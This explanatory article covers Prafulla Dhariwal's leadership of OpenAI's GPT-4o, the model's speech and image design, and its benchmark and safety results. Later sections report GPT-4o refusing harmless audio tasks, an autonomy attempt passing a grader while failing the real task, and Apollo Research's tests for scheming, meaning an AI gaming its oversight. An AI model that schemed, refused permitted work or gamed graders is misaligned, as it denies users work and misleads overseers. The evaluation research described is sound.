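# Prafulla Dhariwal and GPT-4o: who led OpenAI's first natively multimodal model, how it works and how it was judged

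## Who led GPT-4o, and what Altman credited Dhariwal with

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards, describes a network that takes in text, sound, images and video, and produces text, sound and images. Engineers call each kind of input or output a modality. The model processes all of them as tokens, the small units into which software cuts text, sound or an image. OpenAI's earlier voice feature for ChatGPT used a chain of separate models. One transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first natively multimodal model, or omni model, which is a single network that learns from several modalities together. OpenAI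 first put it through the main training run, known as pre-training, and then through post-training, which shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users complained.

Two days after the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly credited one researcher, Prafulla Dhariwal, with making the model happen. Some news outlets then described Dhariwal as the man who created GPT-4o. OpenAI's own records support Altman's statement fairly well, but they give much less support to the claim that Dhariwal created the model.

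### From music and pictures to a combined model

Dhariwal comes from Pune, in western India, and studied computing, mathematics and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Fortune India, he joined OpenAI as a research intern in May 2016. *OpenAI ChatGPT 4o wouldn't have been possible without this Indian man* (Singh, 2024) gives his graduation year as 2017, which would mean he joined before finishing his degree. His publications are a better guide to why he came to lead this project than the olympiad medals and exam scores that press profiles dwell on.

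On his homepage, *prafulladhariwal.com*, Dhariwal gives his fields as generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text, pictures or sound, and unsupervised learning, which does without labels that people have attached to the data. Four of the projects on his publication list come up in nearly every account of his career:

- Glow (2018), written with Durk Kingma, is a reversible image generator. It turns a picture into random-looking numbers through steps that also run backwards, so that fresh random numbers fed in at the far end come out as a new picture.
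- Jukebox (2020) generates music as raw audio. Dhariwal's name stands first of six.
- GPT-3 (2020) is the large language model that preceded the ones behind ChatGPT. Its paper has 31 authors, and Dhariwal is the sixth.
- DALL-E 2 (2022) makes pictures from written descriptions. Dhariwal is the second of five authors.

American Kahani's *Meet Prafulla Dhariwal, the Indian American Prodigy Behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's Latest Innovation* (2024) accurately calls Dhariwal one of the co-creators of GPT-3, but the description fits thirty other people equally well. His share of the work on Jukebox and Glow was plainly larger.

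A language model learns to predict the next token in a sequence. To add another modality in the same way, researchers first have to turn it into a sequence of manageable length, which is hard with sound. CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples a second, so a three-minute song runs to almost eight million numbers, far too many for a language model of that period to process at once. Jukebox, a music generator, compressed the audio into what its paper, as quoted in the blog post *Lessons from Prafulla Dhariwal*, calls "discrete codes". A second network could then learn to predict the codes in order, much as GPT-3 predicts pieces of words.

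*Image GPT*, a 2020 OpenAI project whose paper Dhariwal co-authored, trained a transformer, the network design that language models use, on sequences of pixels. The model learned to complete pictures coherently without being redesigned for images. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists Dhariwal as a co-author of a 2020 paper on scaling laws for autoregressive generation. Scaling laws are regular relations between a model's performance and its size, data or computing power. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, basing each element on those before it. OpenAI also describes GPT-4o as autoregressive.

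Text, sound and pictures can all be turned into strings of tokens, and one kind of network can learn to continue any of them, so training a single network on all three is an obvious idea. But it is also expensive, and it might have made the model worse at text.

This account is inferred from the methods, and some of Dhariwal's work doesn't fit it neatly. DALL-E 2 was a separate system that produced pictures by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it step by step, and he spent much of 2021 and 2022 on that family of techniques. His publications also include a paper he co-authored on Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and one on a learning environment for proving theorems. They show that he had worked on language, sound and images by 2022, which few people had, but not that there was a plan for GPT-4o.

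### The omni team and Altman's reply

Dhariwal wrote on X on 15 May 2024 that GPT-4o was the first model to come out of the "omni team" and that the launch had been a "huge org-wide effort". He also thanked colleagues. Fortune India reports that he described the team's origin, saying that a year or so earlier OpenAI had several multimodal projects but no single effort to make its largest GPT models fully multimodal.

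That puts the start of the combined effort at roughly the spring of 2023. It also suggests that the difficulty was partly organisational. OpenAI already had people who could generate images and people who could process speech, but it had no project that used its largest and most expensive models for all of it together, and somebody had to make the case for one.

Altman replied the same day, though some articles date the reply to 16 May, probably because of the time difference with India. He wrote that GPT-4o "would not have happened without the vision, talent, conviction, and determination" of Dhariwal over a long period. He also credited the work of "many others" and hoped that the result would revolutionize how people use computers.

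Altman's claim is narrower than it sounds. It means that Dhariwal was necessary to GPT-4o, and many people can be necessary to the same project, presumably including those who ran the supercomputers. Altman set Dhariwal apart by crediting him with "vision" and "conviction". Those words describe someone who believed in a project before others did and kept pushing, and they fit the origin that Dhariwal recounted. Neither man said in his post, though, who first proposed the merger, who resisted it or who allotted the computing power. Altman was in a position to know all this, but he was also a chief executive praising a member of staff in launch week. Such praise seldom comes with qualifications, and to his credit Altman included one.

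Some coverage played down Altman's mention of "many others". Singh reported that Altman had credited Dhariwal with the "creation" of the model, then quoted the whole reply, including those words, directly below. American Kahani called him the "leading force" behind GPT-4o in the text and the "prodigy" behind it in the headline. Fortune India wrote more carefully that he had reportedly steered the project, which is about right. "Creation" suggests a single author, and there is better evidence on that point than anyone's post.

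### What the contributions list supports

At the end of the system card, which came out on 8 August 2024, OpenAI printed a list of the people who worked on GPT-4o and what they did. It runs to hundreds of names. A selection of the leads gives an idea of how the company divided the work:

| Role or area | Leads |
|---|---|
| Multimodal lead | Prafulla Dhariwal |
| Multimodal organization | Mark Chen |
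| Multimodal program | Mianna Chen |
| Multimodal post-training | Alexander Kirillov |
| Audio pre-training | Alexis Conneau, James Betker |
| Visual perception | Jamie Kiros, Rowan Zellers, Raul Puri, Jiahui Yu |
| Language pre-training | Aidan Clark, Alex Paino, Jacob Menick |
| Language post-training | Liam Fedus, Luke Metz |
| Supercomputing | Rory Carmichael, Christian Gibson |
| Safety | Johannes Heidecke |
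| Audio safety | Saachi Jain |

OpenAI names Dhariwal alone as "Multimodal lead", at the head of that part of the list. Others led narrower areas: audio, vision, or the handling of interruptions in conversation. This is good support for the core of what Altman wrote, because the new thing about GPT-4o was that it made a GPT model fully multimodal.

OpenAI does not define the difference between Dhariwal's title, "Multimodal lead", and Mark Chen's, "Multimodal organization lead". The language side has a similar split, with leads for pre-training and a separate lead for the pre-training organization, so the likeliest reading is that Dhariwal directed the technical work while Mark Chen managed the part of the company that did it. On that reading, two people led the multimodal half of GPT-4o, and Mianna Chen ran the program alongside them.

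The list also strengthens the link to the earlier research, because it shows that some of the same people worked on both, which is stronger evidence than any resemblance between methods. Heewoo Jun and Jong Wook Kim, two of Dhariwal's co-authors on Jukebox, are among the leads for encoders and decoders, the components that convert raw signals into a form the network can use and back again. Alex Nichol and Casey Chu, co-authors on DALL-E 2, are among the leads for visual generation. Mark Chen was also a co-author on DALL-E 2. A good part of the omni team had been publishing together for years, and Dhariwal was a regular member of that group.

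The list shows that GPT-4o had no sole creator. Its multimodal section alone has 21 headings for leads and managers, and James Betker appears under five of them. The language section has another 17, covering areas such as architecture, optimization, data and the tokenizer, and Dhariwal appears under none of those. The people who designed and trained the model for text were also building its ability to speak and see, because a natively multimodal model uses the same network for everything. OpenAI says GPT-4o matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code. Losing that ability would have made the model much less useful, even with a voice, and much of the credit for keeping it belongs to people no newspaper profiled.

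Heidecke led the safety work, with Jain on audio and Tejal Patwardhan on preparedness, OpenAI's term for work on catastrophic risks. OpenAI does not list Dhariwal among the safety leads or core safety contributors, or among those it credits with the system card. His only other credit is for co-writing the launch blog post. Altman's praise is not a reason to credit or blame him for the safety tests, and his job title is no guide to his views on AI safety.

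OpenAI wrote the list nearly three months after Altman's post, and it assigns titles without weighing contributions. Readers can't tell from it whether the multimodal lead made the decisive choices or mainly coordinated the people who did. Still, hundreds of colleagues who knew who had done what could read the list, so it had to withstand more scrutiny than a compliment on X does.

### After GPT-4o

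Later credits suggest that Dhariwal's 2024 title was more than a courtesy. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) listed him in its leadership credits for "Multimodal Organization", the area Mark Chen had led the year before. Gabriel Goh led image generation. The credits also list Dhariwal, Goh and four others under "Foundational Research", so Dhariwal was evidently still doing research, or had at least done some that the image generator relied on.

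In December 2025 OpenAI replaced that generator with a new model for ChatGPT Images. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the announcement, credits Goh as research lead and Dhariwal once more as "Multimodal Lead". Mark Chen had by then become chief research officer. The announcement also lists Dhariwal under "Exec", in a group of fourteen that includes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, so OpenAI was listing him with its senior management nine and a half years after his internship. The credits are now a year old and don't show what post he holds in late 2026.

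## How one network handles text, speech and images

### The chain that GPT-4o replaced

Suppose that in early 2024 a ChatGPT user heard a strange hum in the kitchen and asked aloud, "What's that noise?" The first model in the old chain would have transcribed the question, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would have had to answer from those three words without receiving the sound of the hum.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the launch announcement, describes this voice pipeline and what it lost. GPT-4 received only text, so it could not directly observe tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers. A sarcastic "great" and a delighted one, for example, were transcribed identically. GPT-4 also produced only text, so it could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

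The pipeline was also slow, with users waiting an average of 2.8 seconds for a reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4o responded in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, and compared this to the pace of human conversation. By these averages, GPT-4o was about 9 times faster than the pipeline with GPT-3.5 and 17 times faster than with GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal "GPT-4 omni" combines text, vision, and audio* mistakenly gave 232 milliseconds as the average.

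OpenAI did not explain how it measured these response times, and outsiders have recorded longer ones. Artificial Analysis is a company that benchmarks AI models through the interfaces that developers use. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives 1.49 seconds to the first sound for the December 2024 version of GPT-4o's real-time voice. The test conditions may well differ from those in the ChatGPT app, but 320 milliseconds is best read as what the system could do when everything went well.

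### Predicting the next token, whatever it stands for

GPT-4o, like other autoregressive models, rests on one equation:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n

The left side is the probability of a whole sequence of n tokens. The right side multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any sequence, so x₁ could be a piece of a word, x₂ a short stretch of sound and x₃ a patch of a picture.

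The network estimates the terms on the right. During training, software adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in real sequences. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the network's estimates, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

In the kitchen example, the sequence now includes tokens for both the hum and the question, and every token of the reply can depend on both. End-to-end training, which OpenAI says it used, can also help preserve sounds like the hum. Engineers who train a transcriber by itself reward it for getting the words right, so it can drop a hum or a sigh without penalty. When they train a single network end to end, a poor reply leads to adjustments at every stage from incoming sound to outgoing sound, so the network can learn to keep whatever improves the reply.

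### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

OpenAI has disclosed little about how GPT-4o handles text, speech and images. It trained one network end to end. The training data for text and voice ran up to October 2023 and came from web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video, some of it obtained through agreements with companies such as Shutterstock. OpenAI has not published the network's size, how the model converts sound into tokens, or whether it generates text before speech.

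The credits list leads for encoders, decoders, interruptions and a "real-time AV platform". These titles hint at many other components around the network, but they are weak evidence of how the system is designed.

Moshi, an open speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, shows how such a system can work. Kyutai published the design, and later researchers have described it in detail. GPT-4o may differ from Moshi at every step.

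1. **Sound becomes tokens.** A component called Mimi takes in 24,000 sound samples a second. According to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), it cuts them into 12.5 frames a second and gives each frame eight tokens. The first token holds information about meaning and the other seven hold information about how the speech sounds. Each frame lasts 80 milliseconds, so 1,920 samples shrink to eight tokens.
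2. **The main network predicts text.** At every frame a large transformer reads the user's sound, Moshi's own sound and Moshi's own text, then predicts the next text token. Kyutai calls this running text an "inner monologue". Most of it is padding, as *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains, because a sentence takes far more frames to speak than it has text tokens.
3. **A second transformer predicts sound.** It takes the main network's output and produces the eight sound tokens for Moshi's next 80 milliseconds of speech.
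4. **Tokens become sound.** Mimi converts those eight tokens back into audio while it encodes the next frame from the user.

Mimi chooses each token from a list of 2,048, so each takes 11 bits. With eight tokens per frame and 12.5 frames a second, speech that still sounds human takes only 1,100 bits a second. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts Moshi's delay at 160 milliseconds in theory, the length of two frames, and 200 in practice. GPT-4o's delay of 320 milliseconds is therefore quite believable for a model that works directly on sound.

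This design needs no special mechanism for interruptions. The survey *WavChat* (2024) points out that Moshi does not divide a conversation into turns. It keeps receiving the user's tokens while it speaks, so if the user cuts in, its next prediction is based partly on the interruption, and the most likely output may be silence.

GPT-4o seems to have handled spoken conversation in discrete turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature in which GPT-4o takes in and produces speech, as a single model working this way. Such a system has to detect when the user starts talking, stop the playback and begin a new turn. OpenAI confirms that users could interrupt at any time, but it has not published how much of this work the network did and how much was handled by ordinary software around it.

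### Pictures and the whiteboard

OpenAI has disclosed slightly more about images. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) places the image generator "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o and describes it as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model.

The most discussed clue to how GPT-4o works is an image it made, which OpenAI shows on its page about the image generator. It looks like a photograph of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. The writing, which comes from the prompt, is a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer". It lists advantages, including better knowledge of the world and better lettering inside pictures, and two drawbacks: the amount of data varies greatly between modalities, and the network doesn't adjust its computing power to the difficulty of each part.

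The board lists two remedies: modeling compressed representations and adding "a powerful decoder". A diagram runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels. This design would make sense because a network that predicted every pixel would spend most of its computation on texture that viewers barely notice. If it predicts a compressed version instead, a diffusion model can fill in plausible detail afterwards. Jukebox, the music generator that Dhariwal worked on in 2020, had already modeled compressed representations of sound.

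Still, the whiteboard text is part of a demonstration prompt, and whoever wrote it may have been simplifying or joking. OpenAI never presented it as a specification. heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that the researchers Yan and colleagues also suspected a diffusion stage, citing the whiteboard as an "Easter egg" and the quality and texture of the pictures. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, passes on the "best guesses" that GPT-4o first lays out an image in patches, from top left to bottom right, and then passes this rough version to a diffusion model. On this evidence, the most likely design is a transformer followed by a diffusion decoder. This would also be consistent with OpenAI's word "autoregressive", since the first and larger part of the work would be autoregressive.

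Whatever the internals, putting one model in charge let users upload a picture and then change it through conversation. Previously, Lambert explains, GPT-4o rewrote the user's request and passed the new wording to DALL·E, which could not take the user's pictures as input. DALL·E sometimes drew an elephant after the user had asked for no elephants, and it was hard to tell which model had caused the error.

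### Fewer tokens for the same sentence

GPT-4o also came with a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI published counts for one short greeting in 20 languages:

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens with GPT-4o | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 4.4 times |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 3.3 times |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 2.9 times |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 times |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.4 times |
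| English | 27 | 24 | 1.1 times |

An autoregressive model runs once for every token it produces, so a reply of 33 tokens takes far less computation than one of 145. Developers also pay by the token, and OpenAI charged half as much per token for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo. With fewer tokens at half the price, the Gujarati greeting cost about a ninth of what it had before, and the English one cost a little under half. Shorter sequences also leave more room for the rest of a conversation, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once.

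The old tokenizer used more than five times as many tokens for a greeting in Gujarati as for the same greeting in English. The new one uses about 1.4 times as many. OpenAI chose the greeting, and longer texts may compress more or less well. These counts are for written text, and OpenAI has given no comparable ones for speech.

### What the public got, and when

The Decoder reported that at the May 2024 demonstration, GPT-4o distinguished calm from excited breathing, spoke with different emotions, used a robotic voice and sang on request. The version OpenAI released that day accepted only text and images and produced only text. OpenAI promised an early version of the new voice to paying subscribers "in the coming weeks", and audio and video to a small group of trusted partners.

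OpenAI released the remaining voice and video features slowly. Its outside testers were using voice and video prompts in the iPhone app by late June 2024. On 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, OpenAI still described Advanced Voice Mode as a "limited alpha", and it had instructed the model not to sing. Developers had preview versions of the audio models by October. OpenAI added live video to Advanced Voice Mode later.

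OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation on 25 March 2025, more than ten months after showing examples in the launch announcement. Free users and most paying users got it first, with business and education customers to follow. OpenAI warned that an image often took up to a minute to generate. The company has since replaced that generator more than once, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version from September 2026.

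The staggered release confused people. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that ChatGPT was still making some users' pictures with DALL·E, without indicating which system it had used. He said OpenAI had made the same mistake a year earlier, when it failed to make clear that ChatGPT was still running the old voice system. Some people who gave early opinions of GPT-4o's voice had probably heard the old system.

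### What speaking gains and what it costs

If a single network keeps the information that transcription loses, it should do better on questions about how something sounds. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this at National Taiwan University with an October 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model. They compared it with a pipeline that transcribed the audio and passed the text to a LLaMA language model, using Dynamic-SUPERB, a collection of 180 tasks in speech, music and other sound.

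GPT-4o did better than the pipeline on accent, fluency, pronunciation, emotion and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), and much better at detecting which part of a word the speaker stressed. The pipeline did better on tasks such as counting the separate sounds in a word, where the transcript contains most of the answer. GPT-4o was poor at judging how long a recording lasted and at naming instruments. It also refused some harmless tasks, such as counting the speakers, so its low scores reflect both refusals and inability.

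The drawback is weaker reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) presents 1,000 spoken questions, 250 in each of four categories: judging whether an argument is valid, deciding whether a walk returns to its start, counting objects, and working out who is lying. The company recorded the questions in 23 synthetic voices, had another AI model mark the answers, and averaged the results of three runs.

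GPT-4o got 92% right when it read the questions and wrote its answers, 74% when it read the questions and spoke its answers, and 66% when both were spoken. Most of the loss therefore came from speaking. Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and missed every counting question would still score about 37%, which makes the fall from 92% to 66% severe. A modern version of the old pipeline, with GPT-4o in the middle, lost very little.

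The August 2024 text model scored the 92%, and a separate real-time version from October scored the 66%. OpenAI may have tuned the two differently, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, a developer who needed correct answers in late 2024 was better off with three models in a chain.

Lin, Hu and colleagues at Duke University and Adobe reported a much larger gap in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025). They adapted 2,931 hard questions for speech and tested 12 voice systems on them. OpenAI's gpt-realtime, the 2025 successor to GPT-4o's real-time voice, averaged 11.3%, while the best text model, GPT-5, averaged 54.0%. In competition mathematics, gpt-realtime scored 6.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.8%.

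Those headline figures overstate how much speech lowers performance. GPT-5 was a newer model that could reason at length before it answered. GPT-4o, working in text, averaged only 16.5% on the same questions and 10.4% in mathematics. The gap relative to GPT-4o is about five points, and GPT-4o had access to web search. Lin, Hu and colleagues chose the stronger text model deliberately and say their study cannot prove what causes the difference.

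Their explanation is still a good one. A model that writes can work through a problem and correct itself before showing an answer, while a model that talks in real time has to start almost at once and can't take back what it has said. Extra time alone did not help one open model, Audio Flamingo 3, which did slightly worse in its "thinking" mode even though it took 15 seconds to respond instead of 2.4.

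Better training does seem to help. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.1% on ordinary questions when they came as speech and 19.7% on questions that needed more reasoning. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that brought another open model to 79.6% on spoken reasoning questions, against 83.6% on written ones. So putting speech and text in one network does not have to cause losses as large as those of 2024.

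### OpenAI's voice models since GPT-4o

OpenAI's own later models support the same conclusion. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis, and all but the first are as of early December 2026. The last column gives scores on τ-Voice, a harder test in which the model must carry out tasks for a simulated caller.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime (October 2024) | 66% | not listed |
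| GPT-4o Realtime (December 2024) | not listed | 27.9% |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 83.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning (May 2026) | 71.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning (May 2026) | 96.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra (2026) | 90.1% | 74.5% |

GPT-Realtime-2 still takes in and produces sound, but developers can set how much it reasons before it speaks. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* notes that OpenAI set the default low to keep delays short. With reasoning set to high, the model beats the 92% that GPT-4o scored in text on Big Bench Audio. Several rivals now score above 99%, so that benchmark can no longer separate the best models, but they still have plenty of room to improve on τ-Voice.

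On 8 July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1, which takes in sound while it speaks, as Moshi does. It passes hard questions to a separate reasoning model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking while that model works. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. Its high τ-Voice score in the table is harder to compare with the others, because Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Live-1 extra instructions that the other models did not get.

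OpenAI has partly returned to a chain of models. The model that talks still processes sound directly, so its input can include tone and background noise, but another model handles the hardest reasoning. GPT-Live-1 launched without live video, which OpenAI had promoted as part of GPT-4o in May 2024, so users who wanted video had to switch back to the older voice modes.

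## What the system card reported, and how outsiders judged it

On the day OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o, the public could see a scorecard with four safety ratings. The system card, which describes the tests behind those ratings, came out twelve weeks later.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start work on early versions |
| 8 May | OpenAI updates its risk scorecard for GPT-4o |
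| 13 May | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-4o, with text and image input and text output |
| Late June | The testing by outsiders that the card describes ends |
| 7 August | Date of the report by METR, an independent evaluation group |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

The outside testers were red teamers, people who deliberately look for harmful or faulty behavior. OpenAI counted more than 70 of them at the launch, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, and more than 100 by August, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases, starting with ten people testing an early version that handled only sound and text. In the last phase, 65 people held live conversations with the model in the iPhone app.

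Red teaming therefore continued for about six weeks after the public got the model. The last phase dealt with voice and video, which OpenAI had not yet released, so this is less worrying than it sounds. A more serious gap is that METR and Apollo Research, another independent group, assessed the model only after the text release, so GPT-4o's first users were relying on OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks.

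### Why one borderline score set the overall rating

OpenAI ran those tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for rating a model's catastrophic risks and deciding whether to release it. In 2024 the framework had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. The overall rating was the highest of the four. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and only just reached medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium.

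Taking the highest score is sensible, since an average could hide one dangerous ability. But the rating had no practical effect in this case, because the 2023 framework let OpenAI release a model that scored medium or below after safeguards. OpenAI could have released GPT-4o with either label. A LessWrong post about the system card complained that the medium thresholds did not matter at all and that the high ones were alarmingly high.

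In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was kinder about the rules as a whole, which had exceeded his expectations. He still found them vague in places, thought the "high" threshold for autonomy was too high, and pointed out that the rules would work only if OpenAI followed their spirit.

### Hacking, biology and autonomy

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 tasks from hacking contests in which players search a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. The professional score probably comes from one or two lucky or unusually easy tasks. GPT-4o often started with a reasonable plan, but when the plan failed, it tended not to switch to another.

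In the biology test, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The research version was a good precaution, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. On a separate set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI took the most common of ten answers. This score is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. OpenAI concluded that the model did not help enough to reach medium risk.

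GPT-4o's weakness was clearest in the autonomy tests. One task was to load an open-source language model onto a rented cloud machine and make it available to other programs. GPT-4o completed no task of this kind from start to finish in 100 trials. It could create security keys and log in to machines, but then lost a lot of time to simple mistakes. A few attempts passed OpenAI's automatic grader, but staff who checked them by hand found that the model had failed the real task, for example by starting a web server that never called the language model it was supposed to serve.

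In tests of machine-learning work, GPT-4o could often write short pieces of code but could not reliably complete longer tasks. According to OpenAI's web version of the card, it solved 63% of the company's own coding interview problems on the first attempt and 95% when given 100 attempts. It fixed 19% of the software problems in SWE-Bench, a test built from real code repositories, and failed all ten trials on a set of longer machine-learning tasks from METR.

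### Persuasion

For text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. GPT-4o's material was more persuasive than the human-written material in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall, and this was enough for the borderline medium rating.

The voice study was larger, with more than 3,800 participants, all in US states without a competitive Senate race, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a close election. They listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human ones. The figures on OpenAI's web page appear to be 6.08% against 7.82% for clips and 5.74% against 8.85% for conversations. A week later,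 most of the effect had gone for both human and AI speakers, and OpenAI rated the voice low risk.

This result was mildly surprising because red teamers had got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing. OpenAI's experiment gave little support to that worry, at least for this model and these political messages.

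Later research makes the comparison with humans look less reassuring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or the older GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not tied. Without that information, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods tended to make the models less accurate. Testing one version of a model with one set of instructions can therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a determined user could make it.

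OpenAI nevertheless removed persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, from the framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it to other policies, including investigations of misuse and limits on the use of OpenAI's tools for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that decision. It also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update as a whole but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

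### Safety tests for speech

OpenAI reused its text tests to check whether GPT-4o would refuse harmful requests in speech as it did in text. It turned the written prompts into audio with its own speech synthesizer, Voice Engine, played them to the model and scored a transcript of the reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output in 95% of the text cases and 93% of the audio cases. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of the text cases and 82% of the audio cases.

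An appendix to the same document gives higher figures, 99% safe for text and 100% for audio, and the web version uses those in its main table. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Both pairs support the claim that refusals carried over from text to speech, but the failure rate for risky spoken prompts is much less certain. It is 7%, which is high, by the first set of figures and rounds to zero by the second.

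OpenAI acknowledged that the method also had a weakness. Synthetic speech lacks the background noise, overlapping voices and odd intonation of real conversations, and a transcript leaves out how the reply sounded. Unlike the old voice pipeline, GPT-4o could hear and produce those things, yet most of its speech safety tests ignored them. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that poor sound and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable, and said some of its remedies were still in development.

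Other tests dealt with risks specific to voice:

- **Identifying speakers.** The released model correctly refused to name a person from their voice 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version. It recognized famous quotations, which OpenAI did allow, 83% of the time.
- **Judging people by their voice.** OpenAI wanted the model to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker was, and to answer cautiously about accents. It did so 84% of the time, up from 60%, which still leaves about one answer in six wrong.
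- **Accents.** With 27 English voice samples from many countries, GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse than with OpenAI's own synthetic voices.

### What METR and Apollo found

METR gave GPT-4o the tools to act as a simple agent and set it 86 tasks in 31 families, including software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task was to write a short data-conversion script, which could take an expert as little as five minutes. Another was to train a program to classify monkey calls, which would take an expert nearly 16 hours. METR considers the ability to do such tasks a prerequisite for the capabilities it worries about, such as spreading without human help or speeding up AI research.

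OpenAI says METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. The web version of the card omits that sentence and gives smaller totals of 77 tasks and 30 families. According to METR's own report, as quoted by a LessWrong reader, GPT-4o "appeared more capable" than GPT-4 Turbo. Both statements can be true, because a visible difference need not be statistically significant, but OpenAI's summary sounds more reassuring than METR's wording.

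METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the work as a partnership with OpenAI and notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. The main limit was that METR used a basic agent and made only simple attempts to draw out the model's best performance, so a team that tried harder might have got better results from it.

Apollo Research looked for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its oversight to achieve a goal. To scheme, a model would need to understand its own situation and what other people believe, so Apollo tested those abilities in 14 tasks. GPT-4o was strong at answering questions about other people's beliefs and moderately good at questions about itself. It was weak when it had to use either ability while acting, such as noticing that it could finish a task only by modifying itself. Apollo judged it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming, but Apollo had also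 used basic agents and made only a modest effort to get the best performance from them.

Both conclusions seem right for the 2024 model, and even the critics on LessWrong did not think GPT-4o could scheme. They objected to the timing. The post called the outside assessments better than nothing but said that assessments before release would be much better. The criticism is fair, because a finding in July could not have prevented a release in May.

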